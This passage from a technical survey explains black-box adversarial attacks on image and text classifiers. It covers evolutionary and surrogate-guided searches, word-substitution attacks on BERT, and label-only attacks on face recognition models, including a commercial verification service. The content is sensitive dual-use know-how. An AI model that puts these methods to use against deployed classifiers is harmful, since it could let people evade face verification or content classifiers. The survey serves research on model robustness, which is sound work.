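Evolution produced most of the remaining successes. The (1+1) strategy with Cauchy steps solved nearly half the images within 63 queries, more than random search solved with 10,000. Cauchy steps are usually of ordinary size but occasionally very large. They suit this attack because Meunier and colleagues write each change as ε·tanh(τ), where τ can be any number, so the change stays within the limit ε but would reach it only if τ were infinite. The best changes tend to lie near the limit, so methods that can quickly make τ large have an advantage.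 Meunier and colleagues think this is probably why differential evolution and normal steps did worse. If so, the ranking of the methods might not hold for an attack that writes its changes differently.

Powell's method, which predates deep learning, did worse than random search because its initial phase takes a number of queries proportional to the number of dimensions. With 7,500 values to set, that phase uses up most of the query budget.

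The algorithm mattered more for targeted attacks. With the same tiles and a cap of 100,000 queries, CMA-ES succeeded on every image with a median of 4,692 queries, while the (1+1) strategy with Cauchy steps succeeded on 83.2%. A version of CMA-ES that could only move each tile up or down by the full limit succeeded on 64.2%, although it had been among the fastest in the untargeted test. This may be partly because tiles and full-size changes together exclude too many solutions. Full-size changes can't fully explain the result, because an earlier attack that also used them, but without this fixed grid, succeeded on every image.

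### How coarse should the tiles be?

Coarser tiles leave fewer values to search but exclude more solutions. Meunier and colleagues measured this tradeoff on a CIFAR-10 classifier trained to resist attacks, with a perturbation limit of 0.031 and a cap of 20,000 queries. CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide, so 32 tiles per side is the same as no tiling.

Without tiling, CMA-ES succeeded on 40.2% of images with an average of 2,311 queries. With 20 tiles per side, it succeeded on the same share with an average of 1,676 queries, 27% fewer. With 10 per side, the average dropped to 363, but the success rate also fell to 30.4%. The average was lower partly because the attack no longer succeeded on the harder images.

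More queries probably wouldn't have recovered the lost successes. A grid with ten tiles per side and three colour channels has only 300 values, so 20,000 queries allow about 67 per value. More likely, no solution existed at that resolution, or the search had settled in a local optimum. An attacker can start with large tiles and make them smaller if progress stops, much as QuEry Attack shrinks its squares.

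### Squares, sparse changes and masks

Tiles have fixed positions, whereas the Square attack changes one square at a random position in each step. *Square Attack* (2019) compares updates to squares with updates to scattered pixels, using the same search and the same rule for choosing the direction of change. Scattered pixels took an average of 339 queries and squares took 73, so the shape alone saved 78% of the queries. This is better evidence for the value of a constraint than GenAttack's larger improvement, because the search method stayed the same.

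This method is also called "random search", but unlike the plain random search in Meunier and colleagues' comparison, it builds on each improvement, as the (1+1) strategy does.

The same kind of search works when the attacker may change only a few pixels, by any amount. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2022) applies it to scattered pixels, patches and frames around the edge of the image. The paper reports that, for untargeted attacks with a limit on the number of changed pixels, it outperformed other black-box attacks and even white-box ones on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Gradients are of limited use for such large changes, as with the one-pixel attack.

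An attacker can also use a mask to restrict changes to the parts of the image that seem to affect the classifier's output most. The mask might come from a surrogate's attention or saliency map, like those that guide PriSM's changes. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the perturbation limit.

Suppose a mask selects a fifth of the pixels, which account for 80% of the squared gradient, and that gradients are equal within the mask and equal but smaller outside it. Under an L2 limit, the attacker can make larger changes inside the mask by leaving the other pixels alone. In a linear model, the masked attack then has √0.8, or 89%, of the effect of the best unmasked one, with a fifth as many values to search. An L∞ limit caps the change to each value separately, so leaving the other pixels alone doesn't allow larger changes inside the mask, and the masked attack has only half the effect of the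 best unmasked one. If the unmasked attack would have only narrowly succeeded, the masked one will fail.

A mask also depends on the surrogate. If the surrogate relies on an animal's head and the target relies on the background, the mask may leave out the pixels the attacker needs. The attacker can avoid this by using the map to set each pixel's chance of being changed, and keeping every chance above zero.

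### Searching a latent space

An attacker can learn a constraint from data instead of designing one by hand. The attacker can, for example, train an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which the first compresses an image into a short list of numbers and the second reconstructs the image from that list. The attacker then searches over these lists, which form the latent space, and uses the second network to turn each one into an image-sized change. If each list has 128 numbers, the covariance matrix of CMA-ES has only 8,256 distinct entries, so the algorithm can learn it within a realistic number of queries.

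AutoZOOM, one of the searches that Suya and colleagues seeded, can use an autoencoder in this way. Meunier and colleagues find the idea appealing but object that the attacker needs a suitable dataset and has to train the network first. Training takes no queries to the target, but it may not be worth the effort. On Inception-v3, Alzantot and colleagues report a median of 13,099 queries for AutoZOOM and 11,081 for GenAttack, which only enlarges low-resolution noise. AutoZOOM's changes to the images were also much larger, with an L∞ distance of 0.75 compared with 0.05. The two attacks search differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the autoencoder's effect, but it shows no obvious advantage from using one.

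If the network generates whole images instead of changes, the search space may not include the original. Suppose the limit is 0.05, and the closest image the generator can produce differs from the original by 0.08 in one pixel. Then no candidate meets the limit. Generating only the change and adding it to the original image solves this problem, because a change of zero is always available.

### Replacing words in a text

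Constraints matter even more for text, because changing words at random would usually ruin the sentence. Attacks on text classifiers often replace words with others of similar meaning. If a text has W words and each has T substitutes, there are (T + 1)^W − 1 altered versions. For 20 words with five substitutes each, that is about 3.7 × 10^15. Without the constraint, a vocabulary of 30,000 words would allow about 3.5 × 10^89 texts of the same length.

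Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, compared three sources of substitutes:

- Word embeddings represent each word as a list of numbers, and the substitutes are the words with the most similar lists. Yoo and colleagues used embeddings adjusted to keep synonyms close together and antonyms apart.
- HowNet is a database that describes words by their sememes, which are basic units of meaning. Words with the same sememes can replace each other even if they aren't strict synonyms.
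- WordNet is a dictionary-like database that lists synonyms directly.

Each space also required a substitute to be the same part of speech as the original word, and the new text to score as similar enough to the old one on an automatic measure. The similarity measures differed somewhat between the spaces, so the results don't isolate the effect of the word lists.

Alzantot and others introduced a genetic algorithm for text attacks in 2018, using word embeddings. It keeps 60 versions of the text, combines pairs of them, and mutates each child by picking a random word and trying all its substitutes. In 2020, Zang and others combined HowNet's sememes with particle swarm optimization, in which each candidate moves towards both the best version it has found and the best version any candidate has found. Because each attack used a different search space, it was hard to tell how much the algorithms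 contributed.

### Does the gain come from the space or the algorithm?

Yoo and colleagues ran every algorithm in every space. The table shows the success rates of their untargeted attacks on BERT, a language model they had trained to classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative. The numbers in brackets are the average queries per successful attack. Greedy search tries every substitute for every word and keeps the best single change. Beam search does the same but keeps the eight best versions. The random-order method goes through the words in random order and replaces each with its best substitute.

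| Algorithm | Word embeddings | WordNet | HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 29.9% (61) | 53.9% (118) | 72.3% (279) |
| Greedy search | 39.5% (810) | 63.2% (1,480) | 93.2% (3,668) |
| Beam search | 42.7% (5,546) | 67.3% (9,674) | 95.6% (19,810) |
| Genetic algorithm | 37.6% (5,098) | 62.1% (8,257) | 89.3% (11,015) |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% (20,279) | 74.9% (28,971) | 96.6% (62,346) |

Within one search space, the success rates of the best and worst algorithms here differ by 17 to 24 percentage points. Switching the same algorithm from embeddings to HowNet raises its success rate by 42 to 54 points. The random-order method in the HowNet space succeeds more often than the particle swarm in the embedding space, and uses 279 queries instead of 20,279. A paper that introduced a new algorithm and a looser search space together could therefore report a large improvement even if the algorithm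 were worse than the old one.

Yoo and colleagues found comparisons with this flaw in earlier work. TextFooler, for example, used a different filter from the genetic algorithm it was compared with. Another attack was reported to beat the genetic algorithm but had no constraint to preserve the meaning of the text.

A looser search space also allows more substitutions, so some of its extra successes may be texts that would be invalid under a stricter study's criteria. In this table, attacks in the restricted spaces used fewer queries per success but succeeded much less often. In the Square attack, by contrast, the constraint made good candidates more common.

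The genetic algorithm looks less impressive when every method searches the same space. It beat the random-order method by 8 to 17 points in every column of the table, but used about 40 to 84 times as many queries. Greedy search did slightly better than the genetic algorithm with far fewer queries. Yoo and colleagues tested 15 combinations of model, dataset and search space. The genetic algorithm had a higher success rate than beam search in only one of them, and it used more queries in 11. It also changed more of the text. On the Yelp reviews with HowNet, it replaced 4.2% of the words on average, compared with 2.4% for beam search.

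In the tightest search space, the choice of algorithm can have almost no effect on the success rate. Yoo and colleagues also attacked a BERT model that judges whether one short sentence follows from another. With word embeddings, every algorithm succeeded on between 18% and 20% of the texts, although the average number of queries ranged from five to 1,248. With HowNet, the genetic algorithm reached 89% on the same task, so most of these texts could be attacked, but probably not with the substitutes that the word embeddings allowed. When very different searches all stop at about the same success rate, an attacker will probably gain more by loosening the constraint than by making more queries.

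## How much does a surrogate model's gradient help?

A surrogate's gradient can guide every step of a search, whereas a seed only sets where it starts. In the main tests of P-RGF, a score-based attack on image classifiers, this guidance reduced the average number of queries by 43% to 61%. The reduction depends on the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the target's, but even a surrogate gradient almost at right angles to the target's can help.

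### What one informative direction is worth

An attacker can estimate the target's gradient by measuring the slope of the loss in several perpendicular directions. Multiplying each direction by its slope and adding the results gives the best available estimate.

The squared cosine between this estimate and the true gradient measures the estimate's quality. For any d perpendicular directions that span the space, the squared cosines with the gradient add up to 1. If the directions are random, each has an expected squared cosine of 1/d, so an estimate built from q of them has an expected squared cosine of q/d.

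Now suppose the surrogate's gradient has a cosine of α with the target's. Measuring the slope in that direction contributes α². The rest of the gradient has a squared length of 1 − α² and lies in the other d − 1 dimensions, where q random directions capture a share q/(d − 1) of it. The total is

α² + (1 − α²)·q/(d − 1),

a formula that Cheng, Wu and Zhu (2021), in *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms*, also use.

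For an image of 268,203 values, 50 random directions give an expected squared cosine with the true gradient of about 0.00019. If the surrogate's gradient is about 87 degrees from the true gradient (α = 0.05), adding its direction raises this to 0.0027. An attacker would need about 720 random directions to match that, while adding the surrogate's direction takes only one extra query.

The surrogate makes up for that query whenever α² is greater than 1/d, which here means a cosine of more than about 0.002 in magnitude. The sign of α doesn't matter, because the query shows whether the loss rises or falls.

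This calculation covers only one step. If the attack follows the surrogate's gradient until the target's loss stops falling in that direction, α drops to zero and any further progress must come from the random directions.

### Stretching the mutations

Instead of measuring the surrogate's direction separately, an attacker can build it into the mutations. Maheswaranathan, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *Guided evolutionary strategies*, do this for general optimisation problems. Their method, Guided ES, works like NES but stretches the cloud of random changes along recent surrogate gradients. Its covariance matrix is

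Σ = (w/d)·I + ((1 − w)/k)·UUᵀ.

The k columns of U are perpendicular directions that span the most recent k surrogate gradients. With w = 1 the random changes spread equally in all directions, and with w = 0 they lie entirely within the span of the surrogate gradients. At the recommended w = 1/2, with one surrogate gradient and 268,203 values, a typical change is 518 times as large along the surrogate's gradient as along any direction perpendicular to it.

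On average, the estimate is the true gradient multiplied by Σ and a positive constant. Multiplying by Σ can rotate the gradient by at most a right angle, so the average step doesn't go uphill even if the surrogate is wrong, though a bad surrogate still wastes queries.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that when each step tests one pair of changes, the best w is 0 or 1 for nearly all values of α. The search should ignore the surrogate if α is below √(k/d) and use only the surrogate directions if α is above √((k + 4)/(d + 4)). With one surrogate gradient and 268,203 values, the two thresholds are 0.0019 and 0.0043. The researchers recommend w = 1/2 because α is usually unknown.

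In a test with a deliberately biased gradient, Guided ES first made fast progress by following the surrogate and then continued with random search. The Guided ES paper has no tests on adversarial attacks.

### How P-RGF chooses the weight

P-RGF, short for prior-guided random gradient-free, applies a similar idea to attacks. Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, construct each test direction as

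u = √λ·v + √(1 − λ)·ξ,

where v is the surrogate's gradient and ξ is a random direction perpendicular to it, both scaled to length 1. They derive the λ that minimizes the expected error for a given α, q and d. With q = 50 and 268,203 values, the best λ is 0 for cosines below about 0.0019 and 1 for cosines above about 0.019. When λ is 1, P-RGF uses the surrogate's gradient as its estimate and skips the 50 random tests.

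The attack must first estimate α, the slope along v divided by the length of the target's gradient. Estimating the slope takes one query. P-RGF estimates the length from ten random directions, and repeats this only every ten steps because the length changes slowly. With ten directions, the length estimate is typically off by about 22%.

The next table shows how many purely random directions would give an equally good estimate. The third and fourth columns follow from P-RGF's error formula. The last column comes from testing the surrogate's direction separately, in addition to 50 random ones.

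| Cosine α | Best λ | P-RGF, best λ | P-RGF, λ = 0.5 | Surrogate tested separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 | 50 | 5 | 50 |
| 0.01 | 0.013 | 57 | 28 | 77 |
| 0.02 | 1 | 107 | 107 | 157 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 670 | 659 | 720 |

A fixed weight of 0.5 makes the attack much less effective when the surrogate is poor, because all 50 test directions then share a large component that carries almost no information about the target.

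### Queries with and without the surrogate

Cheng, Dong and colleagues tested P-RGF on 1,000 ImageNet images with ResNet-152 as the surrogate. The attacks were untargeted, with an L2 limit and a cap of 10,000 queries. The table gives the average number of queries per successful attack, with success rates in brackets. "Tiled" means the random part of each test direction used the same value for neighbouring pixels.

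| Target | No surrogate | λ = 0.5 | Best λ | Saving with best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 1,309 (97.7%) | 1,119 (96.5%) | 745 (98.1%) | 43% |
| VGG-16 | 749 (99.8%) | 710 (97.8%) | 331 (99.6%) | 56% |
| ResNet-50 | 673 (99.6%) | 635 (98.7%) | 265 (99.6%) | 61% |
| Inception-v3, tiled | 910 (99.1%) | 1,047 (98.2%) | 649 (99.1%) | 29% |
| VGG-16, tiled | 372 (100.0%) | 634 (99.7%) | 250 (99.8%) | 33% |
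| ResNet-50, tiled | 429 (99.7%) | 552 (99.5%) | 232 (99.6%) | 46% |

The success rates barely change, so on these targets the surrogate mainly saves queries. It saves the most on ResNet-50, which is in the same network family as the surrogate. With tiling, a fixed λ of 0.5 was worse than using no surrogate.

These savings are much smaller than one might expect from the jump from 50 directions to 720. One reason is that the surrogate's gradient resembled the target's less and less as the attack went on, so the average λ fell.

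A surrogate helps less with tiling, because tiling already improves the random directions. Suppose the tiles span 7,500 dimensions, as in P-RGF, and contain 10% of the squared gradient. Then 50 tiled directions are as useful as about 179 ordinary ones, and adding a surrogate with α = 0.05 improves the estimate less than fivefold, compared with about fourteenfold without tiling.

Dong, Cheng and colleagues (2022) added a second version of the attack in *Query-Efficient Black-box Adversarial Attacks Guided by a Transfer-based Prior*. It averages the surrogate's gradient with a query-based estimate instead of biasing the test directions, and it also uses a derived weight.

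### Priors that need no surrogate

*Prior Convictions* uses two priors that don't require another model: the previous gradient estimate and the similarity between neighbouring pixels. Ilyas and colleagues combine them in a method based on bandit optimisation, in which a learner sees only the outcome of the action it tries.

The attack keeps a running guess v of the gradient. At each step it moves the image slightly in the direction of v and uses two queries to compare the guesses v + δu and v − δu, where u is random. It then shifts v towards the better one and carries it over to the next step, so it doesn't start each estimate from nothing. To use the similarity between pixels, the attack stores v at a lower resolution and enlarges it to fit the image.

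On the images that NES could solve, the average number of queries on Inception-v3 fell as follows.

| Limit | NES | With previous gradient | With both priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 1,735 | 1,214 | 703 |
| L2 | 2,938 | 2,421 | 999 |

The previous gradient saved 30% and 18%, and the pixel prior saved a further 42% and 59%.

The cosine formula gives a rough upper limit on how much the previous gradient could save. Successive gradients have a cosine of about 0.9, so an old estimate keeps about 0.81 of its squared cosine with the true gradient at the next step. If each step adds q/d, the total levels off at (q/d)/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3 times q/d. This assumes that changes in the gradient are unrelated to the estimate. But a step downhill tends to reduce the slope in the direction of the estimate, which may be one reason the measured savings are smaller.

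The P-RGF experiments also included the bandit attack with both priors, which averaged 874 queries on Inception-v3, 278 on VGG-16 and 512 on ResNet-50. P-RGF with tiling needed 26%, 10% and 55% fewer queries, respectively, so on VGG-16 the surrogate saved little compared with an attack that doesn't use one. P-RGF succeeded on more images, at least 99.1% for each target compared with 94.9% to 97.2% for the bandit attack, so its averages probably include harder images.

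### What the convergence analysis proves

Cheng, Wu and Zhu study a search that measures the slope in a prior direction and q random ones, then takes a step based on the combined estimate. They assume a smooth, convex loss and no perturbation limit. If the expected squared cosine of the estimate is always at least a, and the step size is the best one for the smoothness constant β, then after T steps the expected gap to the lowest possible loss is at most

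2βR²/(a·(T + 1)).

Here R is the greatest distance to the best point from any point whose loss is no higher than at the start.

Without a prior, the expected squared cosine a is q/d. Adding a prior, however bad, never reduces a below q/d, so the guarantee per step is at least as good. Testing the prior direction takes one extra query per step, or 2% more when q is 50. A useless surrogate therefore does very little harm when the attacker tests its direction separately. The search also still samples random directions from the whole space, so it can reach the best solution, which restricting the search to tiles may exclude.

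A surrogate's usefulness depends on α, so the theorem alone doesn't show that a surrogate will help. Cheng, Wu and Zhu say that α is usually hard to bound for a general prior. They can bound it when the prior is the previous gradient estimate, because short steps change the gradient only slightly. The search then converges at about the same rate, up to constant factors, over a wide range of step sizes.

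In targeted attacks on 500 MNIST images, halving the step size raised the median number of queries from 777 to 1,596 without the prior, but only from 484 to 572 with it.

Real attacks violate the assumptions because a neural network's loss isn't convex, the attacker has to stay within a perturbation limit, and the measured slopes are only approximate. The paper leaves the non-convex case open, so we can't use its bound to predict how many queries an attack on a real classifier will take.

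### Using the surrogate's whole loss function

A gradient describes the surrogate only near the current image. *Efficient Black-box Adversarial Attacks via Bayesian Optimization Guided by a Function Prior* (Cheng, Miao and colleagues, 2024) introduces P-BO, a method that uses the surrogate's loss at every image the attack might try. P-BO uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the target's loss at untested images and gives an uncertainty for each prediction. A Gaussian process normally starts by predicting zero everywhere, but in P-BO it starts from the surrogate's loss and learns only how the target's loss differs from it.

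Suppose the surrogate's loss at image A is 2.0 but the target's is 2.6, so the surrogate is 0.6 too low. At a similar image B, the surrogate's loss is 1.5. If the model assumes a correlation of 0.8 between the surrogate's errors at A and B, it predicts 1.5 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 1.98 for B. At an unrelated image C, where the surrogate's loss is 1.8, it predicts 1.8.

P-BO next adds a multiple of the uncertainty to each image's predicted loss and queries the image with the highest total. If the uncertainty is 1 before any queries, it is now 0.6 at B and still 1 at C. With a multiple of 1, the total is 2.58 for B and 2.8 for C, so the attack queries C.

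The paper proves an upper bound on the search's total regret, which is the sum of how far each query falls short of the best possible loss. The bound is proportional to the size of f − f′, where f is the target's loss function and f′ is the surrogate's. How this size is measured depends on the Gaussian process, and both f and f′ must be functions that the process can represent.

Starting from the surrogate's loss can make this bound worse. If f and f′ are the same size and have cosine similarity r, the size of f − f′ is √(2 − 2r) times that of f, so the surrogate improves the bound only if r is above 0.5. If the functions are unrelated (r = 0), the bound is 41% higher than with no surrogate.

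P-BO therefore multiplies the surrogate's loss by an adjustable coefficient. With the best coefficient, the factor becomes √(1 − r²), which is never more than 1. It is 0.87 for r = 0.5 and 0.44 for r = 0.9. The attacker doesn't know r in advance, so P-BO adjusts the coefficient automatically. Cheng, Miao and colleagues claim only that this largely prevents harm from a useless prior.

P-BO reportedly reached a 100% success rate on CIFAR-10 with an average of fewer than 20 queries, while earlier attacks guided by surrogate gradients needed hundreds. CIFAR-10 images are small, so this query count doesn't apply to ImageNet, although P-BO's reported results there are also an improvement.

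### Which of these searches are evolutionary?

Guided ES is an evolution strategy, but like NES it uses its random trials to estimate a gradient instead of keeping the better candidates. P-RGF and the bandit attack also sample randomly, but they come from the literature on gradient estimation. P-BO isn't evolutionary, since it uses a statistical model to choose each query.

A surrogate can also guide a search that does select candidates. PriSM's SGSA, for example, uses a surrogate to direct the Square attack's changes. Another approach, which Maheswaranathan and colleagues attribute to Hansen (2011), adds candidates from an outside source directly to the CMA-ES population, and selection then discards the poor ones.

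The cosine matters in these searches too. If a (1+1) strategy mutates an image in a direction halfway between the surrogate's gradient and a random direction, and α is 0.05, the mutation has a cosine of about 0.035 with the target's gradient. This cosine is 18 times the typical size for a random mutation, and it usually has the right sign.

### What the surrogate costs

P-RGF computes only one surrogate gradient per step, which takes little computation compared with 50 queries, so most of the computation a surrogate adds usually comes from training it.

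In the P-RGF experiments, the surrogate and the targets were all ImageNet classifiers with the same 1,000 labels. If an attacker had the images but needed the target to label all 1.28 million in the training set, the surrogate would save more queries than the labeling used only after attacks on about 2,300 to 3,100 images. With tiling, the surrogate saves fewer queries per image, so the attacker would have to attack between about 4,900 and 10,500 images. This assumes that the new surrogate is as good as ResNet-152. As Ilyas and colleagues point out, an attacker trains a surrogate only once, so the training effort per attacked image falls as the number of images grows.

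Public models avoid this problem but bring in extra prior knowledge. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, found that existing transfer attacks inadvertently rely on knowledge of the target's training dataset and number of classes. They argue that this violates the black-box assumption and obscures the attacks' true strength. The same objection applies to P-RGF's reduction in queries, which was achieved with a surrogate trained on the target's own dataset.

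Some newer attacks also need training of their own. According to *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026), for example, *DifAttack* trains an autoencoder on pairs of clean and adversarial images, then changes only the adversarial features during the search.

### A surrogate trained on different data

*Cross-domain Cross-architecture Black-box Attacks on Fine-tuned Models with Transferred Evolutionary Strategies* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2022) tested a less similar surrogate. The targets were VGG-16 networks pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned to recognize 65 kinds of household and office objects in one of four image styles. The surrogate was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, which has a different architecture and different labels from the targets.

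To get a useful gradient, the attack has to map the target's classes onto the surrogate's. It averages the surrogate's probabilities over images of each target class, so "alarm clock" becomes a mixture of "analog clock", "stop watch", "wall clock" and others. This requires some labelled images from the target's domain.

The attack, TES, uses Guided ES to search the latent space of a network that generates adversarial changes. TREMBA also searches a latent space, but without surrogate gradients. The table covers untargeted attacks limited to 2,100 queries. Success rates are shares of all test images, including those the attacks skipped because the target model already misclassified them.

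| Image style | TREMBA, success rate | TES, success rate | TREMBA, mean queries | TES, mean queries | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 66.7% | 69.3% | 420 | 301 | 28% |
| Clipart | 44.1% | 45.4% | 1,182 | 1,157 | 2% |
| Product | 84.6% | 87.1% | 371 | 227 | 39% |
| Real World | 75.5% | 79.0% | 443 | 286 | 35% |

So a surrogate trained on other data can still save about a third of the queries, but not always. Zhang and colleagues suspect it helped so little on Clipart because those images look least like ImageNet's.

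The generator mattered far more than the gradient. In a test on Art with the same architecture for surrogate and target, TES succeeded on 71.6% of images with an average of 68 queries, while Guided ES, which searches the pixels directly without a generator, succeeded on 51.9% with an average of 989. The generator provides both a smaller search space and a good starting point, and this comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

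### Targets that resist attack

Against defended models, a surrogate can raise the success rate as well as reduce the number of queries. Cheng, Dong and colleagues tested P-RGF with a smoothed surrogate gradient against three defences that process the input. It raised the success rate from 41.5% to 61.4% against JPEG compression and from 19.5% to 60.4% against random changes to the image. Against a denoising network, the success rate barely changed, from 50.3% to 51.4%, but successful attacks took 20% fewer queries.

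These defences don't include adversarial training, which changes the classifier itself and can make its gradients unlike an ordinary surrogate's. In the seeding experiments by Suya and colleagues, ordinary surrogates saved hardly any queries against a robust target. Steering would probably have the same problem, since it also relies on the surrogate being similar to the target.

More recent work doesn't settle the question. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) studies robustly trained models as surrogates, but its attacks don't query the target while generating an example, so its results don't measure how many queries such a surrogate would save. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) tunes training settings to defend against both transfer and query-based attacks. PriSM (2026) achieves savings similar to P-RGF's, but these include the effect of seeding as well as steering.

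An attacker who doesn't know whether the target is robust can use several surrogates. *RobustBlack* describes BASES, an attack that adjusts the weight of each surrogate according to the target's outputs. The cosine formula suggests that this needn't take many queries. With five surrogates, the attacker can measure the slope along each one's gradient with five queries per step. If just one gradient has a cosine of 0.05, those five queries are as useful as about 670 random ones.

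## What changes when the model returns only its final label?

Most label-only attacks start from an image that already has the wanted label and move it towards the original. The search therefore begins with an adversarial example of sorts and uses its queries to reduce its difference from the original.

### Starting from the other side of the boundary

If GenAttack started from slightly noisy copies of a panda photograph, the model would probably return "panda" for all of them, and the search would begin on a plateau.

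When a model returns only its final label, one way to guide the search is to estimate the missing scores. NES-LO, a label-only version of NES, queries noisy copies of each candidate and counts how often a label comes up. In *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, Dong, Su and colleagues (2019) estimate that a single step takes over 1,000 queries, with about 25 queries per score and 40 scores per gradient estimate.

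Boundary methods do without scores. If x is the original image, the search minimizes

L(x′) = ‖x′ − x‖ if x′ has the wanted label, and ∞ otherwise.

The attacker can calculate a candidate's distance from the original image without the model, so only candidates closer than the current one need a query. Images without the wanted label still form a plateau, but the search starts outside it and can step back whenever it crosses the boundary.

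In one example, an image has two pixel values, and a and b are the changes to them. The model returns "gibbon" if a + 2b is at least 1 and "panda" otherwise. The original image is at (0, 0), and the attacker starts from a gibbon image at (0.9, 0.3).

| Candidate (a, b) | a + 2b | Label | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.3) | 1.5 | gibbon | 0.95 | Starting image |
| (0.6, 0.2) | 1.0 | gibbon | 0.63 | Kept |
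| (0.5, 0.2) | 0.9 | panda | 0.54 | Rejected, wrong label |
| (0.7, 0.2) | – | no query | 0.73 | Rejected, too far |
| (0.5, 0.3) | 1.1 | gibbon | 0.58 | Kept |
| (0.4, 0.3) | 1.0 | gibbon | 0.50 | Kept |

The first move goes straight towards the original as far as it can without changing the label. A binary search finds this point by repeatedly testing the middle of the remaining interval, and ten queries locate it to within 0.001. The search must then move sideways along the boundary to get closer. The closest gibbon image here is (0.2, 0.4), at a distance of 0.45.

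The starting image is a form of prior knowledge. An untargeted attack can usually start from random noise, but a model with a thousand labels will rarely assign the target label to noise, so a targeted attacker needs an example of the target class.

### The evolutionary attack on face recognition

Dong and colleagues search with a (1+1) version of CMA-ES. Each mutation has a random part z and a pull towards the original:

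c′ = c + z + μ·(x − c),

where c is the current image and μ sets the strength of the pull.

Without the pull, almost every mutation would increase the distance, because a random step in so many dimensions is almost perpendicular to the direction of the original image. Dong and colleagues prove an upper limit on the chance of getting closer. For their face images, which have 37,632 values, this limit is about one in 35,000 if the mutations cover every value equally, with a standard deviation of 1% of the current distance. Smaller mutations would succeed more often but reduce the distance less each time. The attack adjusts μ with the one-fifth rule, strengthening the pull when more than a fifth of recent mutations succeed.

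The attack also draws z at a lower resolution, with 6,075 values, and enlarges it to fit the image. It mutates only a twentieth of these values at a time, favouring those that changed most in earlier successful mutations.

The tests used three face recognition models, SphereFace, CosFace and ArcFace. In the impersonation task, the attacker had to make the model match one person's face to a second person, starting from the second person's photograph. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) change per image value, on a scale from 0 to 1, for 500 pairs of faces on ArcFace. The optimization-based attack measures the distance to the boundary along different directions.

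| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary | 0.048 | 0.011 | 0.006 | 0.0035 |
| Boundary Attack | 0.141 | 0.096 | 0.035 | 0.0041 |
| Optimization-based | 0.126 | 0.084 | 0.057 | 0.0088 |
| NES-LO | 0.305 | 0.173 | 0.138 | 0.090 |

The evolutionary attack made the smallest changes at every query budget, but by 100,000 queries the Boundary Attack's changes were nearly as small. The evolutionary attack also made the smallest changes at every budget on ImageNet, in tests with 100 images and two classifiers.

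Most of the gain within the method came from the smaller search space. At 10,000 queries on ArcFace, the typical change to an image was 0.016 when the covariance matrix was fixed and every value mutated. Learning the matrix made almost no difference, and mutating only selected values reduced the change to 0.013. Also searching at a lower resolution, which shrinks the search space, reduced it to 0.006. Even the simplest version needed a smaller change than the Boundary Attack's 0.035, probably because of how it controls the pull toward the original image.

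These laboratory models may be easier to attack than deployed ones. Dong and colleagues also tested a commercial face verification service on ten pairs of images and reduced its similarity score to a yes-or-no answer. After 10,000 queries, the typical change to an image was 0.050, about eight times as large as on ArcFace but well below the Boundary Attack's 0.128.

### EvolBA and its fractal starting images

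*EvolBA* (Tajima and Ono, 2024) uses a population instead of a single child. It samples 117 images around a point on the boundary and checks their labels. It then moves the point toward the samples that the model misclassifies and away from those it still classifies correctly, and uses a binary search to bring the point back to the boundary.

Each generation takes at least 143 queries, 117 for the samples and 26 for the binary search, so a budget of 30,000 allows about 210 generations. Like Dong's attack, EvolBA limits the covariance matrix to its diagonal, but it searches all 150,528 image values.

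The starting image can be noise or a blend that keeps the coarse structure of the original and takes its fine detail from a computer-generated fractal. To make the blend, the attack keeps less and less of the original until the label changes. The blend uses prior knowledge that convolutional networks are sensitive to fine detail, and it needs no surrogate or training images.

Tajima and Ono compared EvolBA with the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJumpAttack (HSJA) in untargeted attacks on 50 ImageNet-sized images. HSJA uses the labels of random points near the boundary to estimate which way the boundary faces. The table gives average L2 distances using one of the two fractals they tested.

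| Classifier | Queries | EvolBA, noise start | EvolBA, fractal start | HSJA | Boundary Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2,000 | 20.3 | 15.7 | 16.1 | 75.8 |
| VGG19 | 30,000 | 3.09 | 3.06 | 3.28 | 3.86 |
| ResNet-50 | 2,000 | 23.9 | 17.8 | 19.2 | 65.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 30,000 | 3.52 | 3.67 | 3.07 | 4.28 |
| Inception-v3 | 2,000 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 50.3 | 75.7 |
| Inception-v3 | 30,000 | 1.85 | 1.85 | 31.5 | 2.05 |
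| Vision transformer | 2,000 | 29.0 | 19.8 | 21.4 | 72.2 |
| Vision transformer | 30,000 | 3.08 | 3.17 | 3.37 | 3.65 |

EvolBA and HSJA were close on three of the classifiers, with HSJA ahead on all three at 10,000 queries. HSJA's result on Inception-v3 looks like a failed run, since even the older Boundary Attack got within 2.05.

After 1,000 queries, EvolBA can also jump by blending a fractal's fine detail into the current image, in case the search is stuck in a local optimum. The jump changed the final distance by at most about 4%, which is too little to mean much with 50 images. For one fractal on ResNet-50, the published distances with and without the jump are identical at every budget, so that row may be a copying error.

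### DACES starts from the original image

DACES, the attack in Duwe, Münz and Hoos's 2026 workshop paper *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks*, approaches the boundary from the opposite side. It starts with no change to the image, so its first samples usually all have the original label. It widens the spread of samples each generation until some cross the boundary, and only then begins normal CMA-ES with 23 candidates. DACES therefore doesn't need a misclassified image to start from, but it suits only untargeted attacks, since widening the noise is unlikely to produce one chosen label.

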